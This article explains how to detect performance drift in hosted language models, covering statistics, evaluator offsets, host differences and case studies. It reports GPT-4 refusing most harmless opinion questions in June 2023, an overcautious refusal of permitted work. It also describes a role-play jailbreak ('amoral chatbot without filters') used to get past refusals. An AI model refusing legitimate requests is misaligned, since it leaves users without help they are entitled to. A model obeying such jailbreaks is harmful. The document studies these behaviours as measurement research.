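Nobody knows the true *pᵢ* of each question, but two runs in quick succession are enough to estimate the noise roughly. The probability that a question flips between two independent runs is 2*pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*), which is twice the variance of the question's score. The noise variance per question is therefore half the share of questions that flip. In the example, five of the 100 questions flip on average, and half of 5% is 0.025, as in the table. The same rule gives a noise floor of 3.4 points for a panel of 50 tasks with *WatchPoint*'s flip rate of 11.5%, about half what the simple formula gave for the coding panel.

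This shortcut assumes that questions flip independently, but *WatchPoint* suggests they may not. Its 980 tasks belong to 50 web projects, and in one project the score fell from 25% to zero because five tasks flipped, all from pass to fail. If related tasks tend to fail together, the score varies more than the flip rate implies. Running the whole panel many times and taking the standard deviation of the scores avoids the assumption, but costs more.

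Outsiders can't verify that a hosted model stays unchanged between runs. Real drift may inflate the estimate if the repeats are spread over a month, while repeats run within ten minutes may miss ordinary variation in traffic and hardware. Spreading them over a day or two is a reasonable compromise. It also helps to run the same panel on a model with public weights, which the evaluator can keep fixed.

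Evaluators can also check their statistical method with a null test, which compares two samples from the same model. Any difference between the samples is due to chance, so a method that regularly finds a significant one has error bars that are too small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses this test and cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors in typical evaluation software are 40 to 60% too small.

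### Comparing two dates

The difference between two scores includes the errors of both. If the errors are independent, their variances add, so when both scores have the same standard error, the standard error of the difference is √2 times as large. For the panel of 100 questions, the standard error of the difference is 2.2 points. An evaluator who applied the simple formula to each date would get 6.1 points and might dismiss a real change as chance.

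To get the smaller figure from actual data, the evaluator makes a paired comparison. This means subtracting the two results question by question before calculating the error. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, writes the variance of a difference as

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

The last term, the covariance, is large when the same questions are hard on both dates, and subtracting it removes the variation that comes from differences in difficulty. For pass-or-fail questions with one run per date, the calculation only requires counting the questions whose result changed. Suppose the score on 100 questions falls from 75% to 65%, with 15 questions going from pass to fail and five from fail to pass. If nothing had changed in the model, changes in the two directions would be equally likely, and the standard error of the difference would be √(15 + 5) / 100, or 4.5 points.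 The fall of 10 points is 2.2 times the standard error, so it would be unlikely to happen by chance. Without pairing, the standard error is 6.4 points, and the same fall is only 1.6 times as large, which could plausibly be chance.

Pairing requires the results for each question, so it can't be done when an evaluator publishes only averages. It also works when comparing different models, although less well, because questions that are hard for one may be easy for another. Wang estimates that on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the gap between a typical pair of models must be at least 12 points to be statistically significant without pairing, and 8 points with it. Combining pairing with averaging over repeated answers reduces this to between 2 and 4 points.

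Questions that come in groups need another correction. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage may get several of its questions wrong. Miller found that treating these questions as independent gave a standard error of 0.44 points, while allowing for the groups gave 1.34. The correction may be smaller for a repeated panel, because the effect of a passage that is always hard cancels when one date's score is subtracted from the other's. Chance that affects a whole group together, as in the web projects, does not cancel. An evaluator can allow for it by calculating the difference for each group and treating the groups, rather than the questions, as independent.

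Averaging *K* independent runs of the panel on each date reduces the noise variance further, to 1/*K* of its single-run value, so four runs halve the standard error. Using more questions also reduces the noise. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) compared several training runs of one model and found a spread of 1.5 points on a 500-task benchmark but 2.7 to 5.3 points on benchmarks with 50 to 127 tasks, and attributes most of the spread to chance in testing. Doubling the questions lowers the noise floor as much as doubling the runs if the new questions are equally noisy. New questions also cover more of what the model does, but adding them partway through a series makes the scores no longer comparable with those from earlier dates.

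Lowering the temperature is a cheaper way to reduce noise, but Miller advises against it, partly because it may only move the variation from the answers to the questions. Suppose a model's chances of passing true-or-false questions are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature zero each chance is rounded to 0 or 1, so the answers stop varying, but the variance between questions triples. This matters when generalising to new questions, but not when repeating a fixed panel. Miller's other objection, which applies in both cases, is that the model behaves differently at the new temperature, so the score no longer describes the system most people use. Rounding also hides small changes, because a question whose pass rate falls from 90% to 70% still counts as a pass.

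### The smallest change a test can find

Before starting a series of tests, an evaluator can work out how large a change it could detect. The calculation has two steps. The first sets the threshold for announcing a change. At the usual 5% significance level, the threshold is 1.96 standard errors of the difference in either direction, and an unchanged model will cross it in 5% of comparisons. (Daily testing therefore produces regular false alarms, which a later section covers.)

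The second step sets the power, the probability of detecting a change that is real. If the true score has moved by an amount δ, the measured differences scatter around δ. For 80% of them to cross the threshold, δ has to lie 0.84 standard errors beyond it, because 80% of a normal distribution lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its centre. Adding the two distances gives the minimum detectable effect:

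minimum detectable effect = (*z* for the significance level + *z* for the power) × standard error of the difference

With these choices, the two *z* values are 1.96 and 0.84, and the multiplier is 2.8. For the panel of 100 questions with one run on each date, the standard error of the difference is 2.2 points, so the minimum detectable effect is 6.3 points. Ten runs on each date reduce the minimum detectable effect to 2.0 points. A smaller change may still cross the threshold by chance, but the evaluator will usually miss it. A result below the threshold is therefore not evidence that the model stayed the same. Showing that it did requires a different kind of test.

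The formula helps explain why Anthropic's evaluations could miss the routing error of August 2025. With the 20-point loss assumed earlier, the average score would initially have fallen by only 0.16 points. Detecting that with the panel of 100 questions would have taken about 1,500 runs before the change and another 1,500 after it. During the worst hour, when the score would have fallen by 3.2 points, four runs would have been enough if all four took place within that hour.

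Agent tests need many runs too. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with the median spread they observed, detecting a 2-point difference on SWE-bench Verified takes about nine runs of each agent, and detecting a 1-point difference takes 36. Those 36 runs amount to 18,000 task attempts for each agent, or for each date if someone is tracking a single endpoint.

Repeats help less when the aim is to generalise to new questions. Miller works through an example with 198 questions, the size of GPQA-Diamond, in which the questions that are hard for one model only partly overlap with those that are hard for the other. Going from one to ten answers per question lowers the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Further repeats would help little, because they can't remove the differences in which questions each model finds hard. If one endpoint is compared with itself on two dates, using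 the fixed panel, and the difficulty of the questions hasn't changed, those differences disappear. Under the same assumptions, the minimum detectable effect is then 11.5 points with one answer per question and 3.6 with ten.

### What borderline questions add and what they cost

In the panel of 100 questions, the 90 that the model always passes or always fails add no noise, but they are also almost useless for detecting small changes. Suppose a change to the served system lowers the odds of success on every question by 10%. A pass rate of 50% then falls to 47.4%, a loss of 2.6 points. A pass rate of 95% falls by 0.5 points, and one of 99% falls by 0.1. The loss is roughly proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), which is greatest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%.

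This makes borderline questions useful in a panel. The 10% fall in the odds would lower the score on the original panel by only 0.26 points, against noise of 1.6 points. On a panel of 100 questions that the model answers correctly half the time, it would lower the score by 2.6 points, against noise of 5 points. The second panel is noisier, but the drop is about three times as large relative to the noise, so detecting it takes only a tenth as many runs.

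Finding those questions takes a lot of testing. If the model passes a question 90% of the time, it has a 41% chance of failing at least once in five runs, which would make the question look borderline. Wang warns that when answers are this noisy, a few questions can't give a reliable signal, and evaluators can't reliably tell which questions cause the noise.

Selecting questions by their results can also make a score appear to change when the model has not. If an evaluator keeps only the questions that the model failed in one run of the original panel, these will be, on average, 20 questions that it always fails and five that it passes half the time. In the next run, the same model will typically pass two or three of those five, and its score on the selected questions will rise from zero to about 10%. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) raises a similar objection to Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark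 that admitted only questions that five particular models had failed. Other models will tend to look better by comparison. For a panel, the remedy is to discard the runs used for selection and measure a new baseline.

A borderline panel also exaggerates changes compared with the full benchmark. If the model's pass rate on the ten borderline questions falls from 50% to 40%, its score on all 100 falls by only one point. A large change in the model can also make the borderline questions easy or impossible.

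Easy questions also belong in the panel because they make faults easier to notice. If the model has passed a question in each of 50 runs, a failure is unusual, and several such failures on one day suggest a fault such as corrupted output. The same number of extra failures would be much harder to notice in a panel made up only of questions the model passes half the time, since it would be expected to fail half of them anyway. With unsafe acts that almost never happen, a small panel may record none even after a large relative increase.

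## Why do independent evaluators disagree about the same model?

Running a test more often reduces chance error, but two evaluators can each average hundreds of runs and still publish different scores for the same model on the same day. This remaining difference, the evaluator offset, can be large. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of LLaMA 65B, an early open model from Meta. Its published scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, include 63.7 and 48.8. The scores differed because they came from different harnesses, the software that runs and scores the test.

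### Choices inside the harness

Prompt wording usually has little effect on how recent reasoning models score on simple tests, and Epoch AI's gpt-oss experiment found no significant effect on GPQA-Diamond. Sampling settings can matter more. After Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking, users reported odd benchmark scores, and Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* attributes a significant portion of them to wrong sampling settings. Moonshot's API now enforces a temperature of 1.0 when the model reasons. An evaluator who used temperature zero for every model, to treat them equally, might have scored this one too low.

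Reasoning effort and token limits interact, because at high effort a model may write tens of thousands of tokens before it answers, and a low limit cuts it off first. Epoch AI found that gpt-oss-120b needs more than 32,000 tokens for a proper run of GPQA-Diamond. A lower limit reduces scores on the questions that take the most reasoning.

Agent tests add a scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and instructions. Switching scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified changed GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. Epoch AI considers the scaffold the most influential choice in setting up a test. Evaluators who want to compare models tend to use one standard scaffold for all of them, while those who want to find a model's best performance use a product such as Claude Code. Both approaches are reasonable, but they give different scores. According to Epoch AI's page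 on *Terminal-Bench*, a benchmark of command-line tasks, some products also adjust the reasoning effort themselves in ways the evaluator can't correct.

The computer an agent works on can also affect its score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports a 6-point gap on Terminal-Bench 2.0 between the setups with the most and the least computing resources. The interface for sending requests can have a larger effect. On tau-bench, which simulates customer service, the Chinese developer MiniMax reported a 23-point difference between its own interface and the standard one that most harnesses use.

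Evaluators sometimes leave out tasks they can't get to run. OpenAI tested o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified because of infrastructure problems. A score of 70% on 477 tasks could be anything from 66.8% to 71.4% on the full set, depending on the results for the missing 23.

The harness then has to find and mark the answer. If its code doesn't recognise the format of a correct answer, it marks the answer wrong. Batzner and colleagues looked for such problems by rerunning 14 tests from HELM, Stanford's collection of benchmarks, on three models. On one test, the official records for a model called Pythia contained only empty responses, all marked zero, while the rerun produced text and a few correct answers. On another, the same procedure selected different questions because a change in the data-processing software had reordered the rows of data.

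Evaluators usually need another language model to judge free-text answers. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) found that the choice of judge explained 8.7% of the variance in scores, while the way the judge was prompted explained 1.2%. For summaries, the choice of judge explained 44%. *CyclicJudge* (2026) found that consistent differences between judges made up more than 94% of the variance of a model's benchmark score on MT-Bench, a set of conversation tasks. Averaging over many questions and answers removes much of the other error but does not correct for how lenient the judge is.

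The benchmark can change too. Terminal-Bench 4.0, released in 2026, set new limits on time, processors and memory, fixed some tasks and removed others that had become too easy. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* page lists eight tasks removed and 20 revised, leaving 66 of the previous 74. If a model had solved 60 of the 74, including the eight removed, its score would fall from 81% to 79% even if its answers stayed the same.

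### The company that serves the model

Epoch AI concluded that the choice of API provider causes the largest swings in scores, especially for open-weight models, which any company can host. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that 23 providers offered DeepSeek-V3/R1 in late 2025. Two evaluators can easily test different endpoints without noticing. Batzner and colleagues found that 98% of the results in their database didn't identify the hosting platform, so readers usually can't check which one was used.

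Epoch AI measured the effect of the host by running several open models on GPQA-Diamond through many hosts, four times each, and keeping everything else constant. GLM-4.6 scored around 80% at the best hosts and below 40% at the worst, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*. Some hosts rejected requests for exceeding a rate limit. Others returned empty or truncated answers, or enforced lower token limits than they advertised. Hosts also handled the new GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the established Qwen3. Evaluators want to test new models quickly, so they often test them when hosting is least reliable.

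The 40-point gap overstates the difference in answer quality, because Epoch AI retried each failed request up to three times and counted it as a wrong answer if it still failed. That is sensible for judging a host, since a user would have received nothing, but Epoch AI normally clears such errors before it publishes a model's score. Evaluators with different rules for failed requests could disagree widely about hosts like these.

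In August 2025, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis compared hosts of gpt-oss-120b on AIME 2025, a 30-question mathematics competition. Willison (2025) recorded the results twice, five days apart, in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*. Each score is the median of 32 runs.

| Host | August 15 | August 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Cerebras, Nebius, Fireworks, DeepInfra, Novita, Together | 93.3% | 93.3% |
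| Parasail | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Groq | 86.7% | 93.3% |
| Amazon | 83.3% | 80.0% |
| Azure | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| CompactifAI | 36.7% | not shown |
| Google Vertex | not shown | 83.3% |

Microsoft said Azure had been running old software that ignored the reasoning-effort setting, so every request ran at medium effort. It said it had since fixed this. CompactifAI sells heavily compressed versions of models, which probably explains its score. Amazon's fall amounts to one question in the median run and could be chance. Azure's rise of 13 points in under a week is a real change in one endpoint, and an evaluator who used Azure on August 10 would have published a poor score for a model that was fine elsewhere.

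The provider effect was still present a year later, though its size depends on the model. On August 4, 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) launched an index that compares each host of a model with a reference copy, which the company runs itself using the official weights and the developer's recommended settings. Some hosts of gpt-oss-120b scored 22% on a test of software tool use, compared with 37% for the reference. The GLM-5.2 hosts with the tightest output limits scored at most half as high as the reference on hard academic questions, because the limits cut off the model's reasoning. Most hosts of DeepSeek V4 Pro were statistically indistinguishable from the reference.

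Host differences have also undermined a safety finding. Arun Jose reported in 2025 that DeepSeek's R1 model often produced illegible reasoning, which would make the model harder to monitor. When nostalgebraist reran the code with another host (*R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, 2026), the average illegibility score fell from 4.30 to 2.28 and the share of wrong answers fell from 40% to 29%. Both hosts apparently served the model at the same numerical precision. Jose accepted that bad hosting had contaminated the results.

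Intermediaries make such accidents more likely. Unless the user names a host, OpenRouter chooses one for each request, partly based on availability. *Not pinning your OpenRouter provider might invalidate your …* (2026) points out that a baseline run on Monday and a second on Tuesday could reach different hosts, and that a larger sample wouldn't fix this because the choice isn't random.

Resellers' endpoints for closed models may also not match the model advertised. *KBF* (2026) tested 42 endpoints on eleven reseller platforms and flagged 12 as inconsistent with the advertised model. Ten of the 12 were advertised as Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Sonnet 4.6, the two most expensive closed models in the audit.

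### Do developers inflate their own scores?

One reason to want independent evaluators is that developers benefit from high scores. Epoch AI checked whether this incentive affected GPQA-Diamond results by comparing published scores for eight leading models from 2023 to 2025 with its own.

| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | 2.2 |
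| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | 2.7 |

None of the differences is statistically significant, and Epoch AI concluded that systematic overestimation is rare. Developers measured all the scores themselves except the Mistral figure, which came from a third party whose result Mistral had endorsed. Six of the seven developer-measured scores were higher than Epoch AI's, and the average difference was 1.1 points. A split at least that uneven, in either direction, would occur by chance about one time in eight.

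The test is also rather lenient, because its standard errors are roughly what one would expect from the choice of 198 questions. Both sides used the same questions, so that part of the error mostly cancels. The comparison covers only one model per developer on a single, simple benchmark. It rules out gross inflation there but provides little evidence about agent tests, where developers can choose far more settings.

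Even if most developers report honestly, independent evaluators are useful because they can keep repeating a test long after launch and can disclose more about how they ran it. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined 180 combinations of model and benchmark with scores from both developers and outside evaluators. The developers' entries included none of the basic settings needed to rerun a test, such as the temperature and token limit. The outside evaluators' entries included only 17% of them.

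In the same database, only one party had reported results for 98.2% of the nearly 50,000 combinations. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% of the scale in 94 of 181 groups. That threshold does not account for chance, so 94 is an upper limit on the number of real disagreements of that size.

### One difference, two unknowns

Suppose evaluator A reports a score of 71 for an endpoint in March and evaluator B reports 64 in June. Leaving chance aside,

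drift + (B's offset − A's offset) = 64 − 71 = −7

This is one equation with two unknowns, drift and offset. More runs by A in March or by B in June would make the −7 more precise, but they wouldn't show how much of it comes from each.

One more reading solves the problem. If A tests the endpoint again in June with the same harness and gets 70, then

drift = 70 − 71 = −1

difference in offsets = 64 − 70 = −6

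If A gets 65 instead, the drift is −6 and the difference in offsets is −1. A's June reading appears in both calculations with opposite signs, so an unlucky run shifts points between drift and the difference in offsets. If each reading has a standard error of 1.5 points, each result has a standard error of 2.1. An offset difference of −6 would be clearly real, while a drift of −1 could easily be chance. A's June reading is the one most worth repeating because it affects both results.

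It has to happen in June, because by September the provider may have changed the system again, and nobody can go back to obtain B's missing reading for March. As a fallback, A and B can both test a model with public weights, served in the same way, and use the gap between their scores to estimate the offset. This assumes that the offset is the same for every model, which is doubtful because the same kind of change in scaffold changed GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15.

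### Crossing evaluators with dates

In a crossed design, every evaluator tests the endpoint on every date. Each reading then has five parts:

reading = overall level + effect of the date + evaluator's offset + interaction + chance error

The interaction is the part of an evaluator's score on a given date that neither the date nor the evaluator's usual offset explains. When two evaluators each test the model on two dates, an interaction means they disagree about how much its score changed. All three rows of this invented example contain the original 71 and 64.

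| A: March → June | B: March → June | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 71 → 70 | 65 → 64 | Drift of −1, offset of −6 |
| 71 → 65 | 70 → 64 | Drift of −6, offset of −1 |
| 71 → 70 | 71 → 64 | No single drift fits both evaluators |

In the last row, B may have changed its harness without recording it, or the provider may have lowered the default reasoning effort, which would affect only B if B relies on the default and A doesn't. The six-point disagreement may also be due to chance. It combines the errors of four readings, each with the same standard error of 1.5, so its own standard error is 3. At two standard errors the disagreement is borderline, and only repeated runs on each date could show whether it is due to chance.

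With more evaluators and dates, there is more data to check whether the offsets between evaluators are steady. Three evaluators testing on four dates produce 12 readings. Estimating an overall level, two differences between evaluators and three between dates uses six degrees of freedom, which leaves six for the check. Evaluators can skip some dates as long as their readings overlap. If A tests in March and June and B tests in June and September, the change from March to September is A's change plus B's, though with a larger error.

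This approach comes from generalizability theory, a branch of psychological testing that studies how far a score obtained under one set of conditions holds under others. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), models from seven providers each scored the same set of calls, which made it possible to separate a scorer's general leniency from its other disagreements with the rest. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) warns that consistency between runs with one prompt and one model is evidence only about that prompt and model. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) finds that more questions, prompt variants and repeats reduce error within a design, but only averaging across designs reduces the effect of the scoring method, so B could repeat its test many times and still be six points below A.

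Artificial Analysis has published scores for the same model on several hosts at two dates, which is close to a crossed table with hosts in place of evaluators. In August 2026, its *gpt-oss-120b (high) Benchmarking und Analyse von API-Anbietern* gave Google 72% of the reference score, Groq 86% and Amazon 101%. Later that year, its *gpt-oss-120b (high) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* gave them 78%, 90% and 104%. Scores rose for 11 of the 12 hosts that appear with scores on both pages, and the average change across the 12 was 2.8 points.

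It's unlikely that 11 companies all improved their service at once, and the test had changed in the meantime. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology* lists corrected answers for two of the 25 long-document questions, a new judge model and more repeats. Each host's score is also divided by the same reference copy's score, so a slightly lower reference score would raise every host's percentage. The common rise therefore can't be separated from the change of version. Differences between hosts are easier to interpret. Google gained six points while Parasail lost one, which might reflect real changes, though the confidence intervals would have to be narrow enough to show it.

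### When two evaluators count as one

A second evaluator's agreement is informative only if the two could have made different mistakes. Suppose *n* evaluators have errors of the same typical size, and the correlation between any two of them is ρ. Their average is then as precise as the average of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

fully independent evaluators. With a correlation of 0.5, three evaluators are worth 1.5 independent ones, and ten are worth only 1.8.

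Some evaluators publish scores they copied from another source. Epoch AI takes its Terminal-Bench data from the benchmark's own leaderboard, so a score that appears on both sites comes from a single measurement. Some model developers also copy scores. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on open-weight models and found that 22 took at least some of their comparison scores from other reports, while only eight reran the rival models under the same setup.

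Evaluators who run their own tests may still share questions. If the answer key is wrong, as it was for those two long-document questions, they all make the same error, and if the questions leak into a model's training data, all their scores rise. Similarly, if they share harness code, a bug that misses correct answers affects all of them. Sharing code reduces the offset between evaluators, which makes their scores easier to compare, but their agreement is then weaker evidence that the score is right.

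Evaluators have to test the same endpoint to confirm that it has drifted, but at least one of them should use another host if they want to show that the model itself has changed. During Anthropic's server faults of 2025, two evaluators using its own API could both have measured a drop in scores that a third, using Vertex AI, would hardly have seen.

A shared judge is a particular problem in a long series of tests, because a change in the judge can look just like drift in the model being tested. The judge is often a hosted model itself, and if its provider updates it, scores may move on the same day for every evaluator who uses it. In a crossed design, this shift would be counted as an effect of the date. Rescoring a stored set of old answers with the current judge would reveal the change, since those answers can't have drifted.

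## What have repeated tests of the same hosted models found?

Most of the evidence about drift comes from individual evaluators who repeatedly ask the same model the same questions. This removes the evaluator offset as long as the harness stays the same. The changes an evaluator can detect then depend on the questions, the number of runs and the rule for declaring a change.

### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

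By the summer of 2023, many users were convinced that GPT-4 had got worse since its release. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) seemed to confirm it. Chen and colleagues sent the same prompts to the March and June snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 available through OpenAI's API, at a temperature of 0.1, and compared the answers on eight tasks.

In the best-known task, the models had to judge whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime, using a prompt with an instruction to think step by step. Half the numbers were prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June, about the same as random guessing, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. GPT-4's average answer shrank from 638 characters to four. The June version no longer wrote out its reasoning and gave only a verdict, nearly always that the number was not prime.

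For the coding task, Chen and colleagues took 50 easy problems from LeetCode, a site of programming exercises with an automatic judge. The judge accepted 52% of GPT-4's answers in March and 10% in June. The June version had started to put formatting marks around its code, which chat programs use to display code neatly, and the judge could not run code with them. When Chen and colleagues removed everything except the code, the March score stayed at 52% and the June score rose to 70%.

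The fall in code that ran as delivered, from 26 of the 50 problems to five, is far too large to be chance. The rise in correct code, from 26 to 35, is borderline with so few problems, at 1.9 standard errors if the two scores are treated as independent.

Changes in formatting can also raise a score. In one test, GPT-4 answered questions that require combining several Wikipedia passages, using an agent program that required each reply to follow a set format. The share of answers that matched exactly rose from 1.2% with the March version to 37.8% with the later one. In one example, the March version found the right answer, but the program could not read its reply and returned an error message.

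On questions from the US medical licensing exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of its answers changed. If no answer changed from one wrong option to another, about 8% of the answers went from right to wrong and 4% from wrong to right. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by only 0.8 points, but 27.9% of its answers changed. A small change in average accuracy can therefore hide many changes that matter to someone who relies on particular answers, though some of these changes will be due to chance.

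Chen and colleagues measured how large that chance part can be on a different task, a survey of 1,506 opinion questions. When they ran the March version of GPT-3.5 twice, 2.8% of its answers differed between the runs. For the June version, 7.0% differed. Between the two versions, 27% of answers differed.

### How the choice of questions set the size of the fall

The first version of the paper used 500 numbers in the primes task, all of them prime. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, pointed out that a model could therefore get a perfect score by always answering yes. They tested the same snapshots on 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. The March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed that these numbers were prime, and the June version almost always guessed that they were composite, so the apparent collapse was mostly a switch from one default answer to the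 other.

Chen and colleagues later added 500 composites, which produced the figures of 84.0% for March and 51.1% for June. Their published breakdown for June implies that GPT-4 got 2.4% of the primes right and 99.8% of the composites. The text gives no breakdown for March, but the two halves averaged 84%, so GPT-4 must have scored at least 68% on each.

| What the test counted | March | June | Change in points |
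|---|---|---|---|
| Primes only | at least 68% | 2.4% | −66 or worse |
| Primes and composites | 84.0% | 51.1% | −32.9 |
| The same numbers, without the instruction to reason | 59.6% | 51.0% | −8.6 |
| Composites only | 68% to 100% | 99.8% | between −0.2 and +32 |
| Code as delivered | 52% | 10% | −42 |
| Code with the formatting removed | 52% | 70% | +18 |

Every row compares the same two snapshots of GPT-4. An evaluator who tested only prime numbers would have reported a severe drop in performance, while one who tested only composite numbers would have reported no drop and possibly a large gain.

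The March version scored at least 68% on Chen and colleagues' composites, which doesn't fit the description of a model that almost always guesses "prime". Differences between the two sets of numbers explain much of the discrepancy. Chen and colleagues drew their composites at random from between 1,000 and 20,000, and about 95% of the composites in that range have a factor below 30. A model can often spot these quickly because many are even or end in 5. Narayanan and Kapoor had removed all numbers with such small factors to rule out shortcuts. The March version could apparently use the shortcuts when it reasoned in writing, but could not carry out a full test for primes.

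### Had GPT-4 lost a capability?

Narayanan and Kapoor argued that GPT-4's behaviour had changed but that the paper did not show a loss of capability. A model gets its capabilities from pre-training, which takes months and which developers do not repeat for an existing model. Fine-tuning, the cheaper training that follows, affects which capabilities the model shows in response to a given prompt. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expected capabilities to stay much the same across updates, while behaviour could vary a lot.

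They also doubted that the models had much ability to identify primes in the first place, and called all four snapshots "equally awful" at the task. In one transcript, the March version of GPT-4 listed every prime that might divide 19,997, then said that none did, without doing any of the divisions.

The later version of the paper supports part of this argument. One added task was to count the "happy" numbers in a short interval. (A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of its squared digits eventually gives 1.) Between the earlier version of GPT-4 and the June version, accuracy fell from 83.6% to 35.2% with an instruction to reason step by step, but rose from 27.0% to 32.0% without it. Since the June version was no worse at answering directly, most of the fall came from it no longer working through the problem when told to.

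But the March version seems to have been able to solve many of these problems by reasoning in writing, which the June version usually didn't do. The March version scored 83.6% on happy numbers, which is hard to reach by guessing, and it did much better than the June version on the mixed set of primes and composites, so "equally awful" goes too far. A panel with fixed prompts can't show whether the June version could still have solved the problems this way with a different prompt.

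Narayanan and Kapoor say that a change in a model's behaviour can affect users much as a loss of capability would. For example, a program that runs a model's output directly as code breaks when the model adds formatting, even if the code itself is better than before. An evaluator who wants to know whether behaviour or capability changed has to score the answers in more than one way, such as with and without counting formatting errors.

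### Refusals in the same comparison

Chen and colleagues also sent the models 100 questions that they should not answer directly, and labelled all the responses by hand. GPT-4 directly answered 21% of the questions in March and 5% in June. GPT-3.5's rate rose from 2% to 8%. This rise is only six answers, about two standard errors, so it is much less certain than GPT-4's improvement.

They then repeated the questions with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals. This one asked the model to play an amoral chatbot without filters. GPT-4's rate of direct answers fell from 78% in March to 31% in June, while GPT-3.5's fell only from 100% to 96%.

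GPT-4 also became much less willing to answer harmless questions. Its response rate on the opinion survey, which used questions from public polls, fell from 97.6% to 22.1%. In June it often replied that, as an AI, it had no personal opinions. Someone who tracked only the harmful questions or only the survey would have seen the model become safer or far less helpful, but not both.

Its refusals had become shorter too. In one example, the March version explained in a paragraph why it would not help, while the June version apologised in a single sentence. Both replies get the same safety score when the score counts direct answers.

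### Two sudden steps in seven months

Comparing two snapshots can't show when the users of an alias moved from one to the other. In *ChatLog*, Tu, Li and colleagues (2023) repeatedly tested the alias itself. From March 5, 2023, they sent the same 1,000 questions to `gpt-3.5-turbo` three times a day and averaged the three results. The questions came from a forum where people ask for simple explanations. The main score was the share of words in the model's answer that also appeared in a reference answer.

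Over 207 days, this score changed in two steps.

| Period in 2023 | Average score | Standard deviation between days |
|---|---|---|
| March 5 to March 23 | 0.2816 | 0.0035 |
| March 24 to May 9 | 0.2965 | 0.0020 |
| May 10 to June 27 | 0.2960 | 0.0019 |
| June 28 to August 14 | 0.2457 | 0.0015 |
| August 15 to October 2 | 0.2457 | 0.0016 |

Tu and colleagues divided the difference between neighbouring periods by its standard error and counted any result beyond 2.58, the threshold for 99% confidence, as a change of version. The two steps were 17 and 142 standard errors. The other two comparisons, each between two halves of a flat stretch, gave 1.0 and 0.2. They seem to have chosen the periods after looking at the data, which would make the rule too lenient in borderline cases but could not explain a difference of 17 standard errors.

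The second step was about 25 times as large as the normal day-to-day variation, so one day's run would have revealed it. It came about two weeks after OpenAI released a new version, which fits the company's practice of moving the alias some time after a release.

Word overlap measures style more than quality, since a correct answer can use different words from the reference. Tu and colleagues therefore also ran 20 standard language tests each month. From March to April, the score on a reading-comprehension test called SQuAD fell from 58.1% to 48.2%, while accuracy on school mathematics problems barely changed (78.0% to 77.7%). From June to July, the mathematics score fell to 73.4%. The two updates thus affected different abilities. The daily word-overlap score rose after the first update and fell after the second, but it could not show which abilities had changed.

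### MarginLab and the fault of January 2026

In late January 2026, MarginLab's tracker showed that Claude Code's score had fallen by about four points over 30 days. Each day, MarginLab ran Claude Code with Opus 4.5 on 50 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, a collection of software problems, and compared the results with a baseline of 58%. It calculated 95% confidence intervals for daily, weekly and monthly averages and labelled the monthly fall statistically significant.

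Around the same time, Anthropic disclosed a fault in Claude Code's harness that had lasted from January 26 to January 28. It would be natural to conclude that the tracker had caught this fault, but the arithmetic is against it. If three days in 30 are responsible for the whole fall in the average, then

fall on each of the three days = 4 × 30 / 3 = 40 points

Claude Code would have had to score about 18% on each of those days. MarginLab's chart began on January 8, so the average may have covered as few as 22 days. Even then, the score would have had to fall 29 points on each of the three days. The threshold for a single day was 14 points, so either fall would have stood out on the daily chart. The daily intervals nearly always included the baseline.

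The fault could still have contributed. If it lowered the score by 10 points on each of the three days, it would account for one of the four points. The other three would need another explanation, such as chance or one of Anthropic's other updates to Claude Code.

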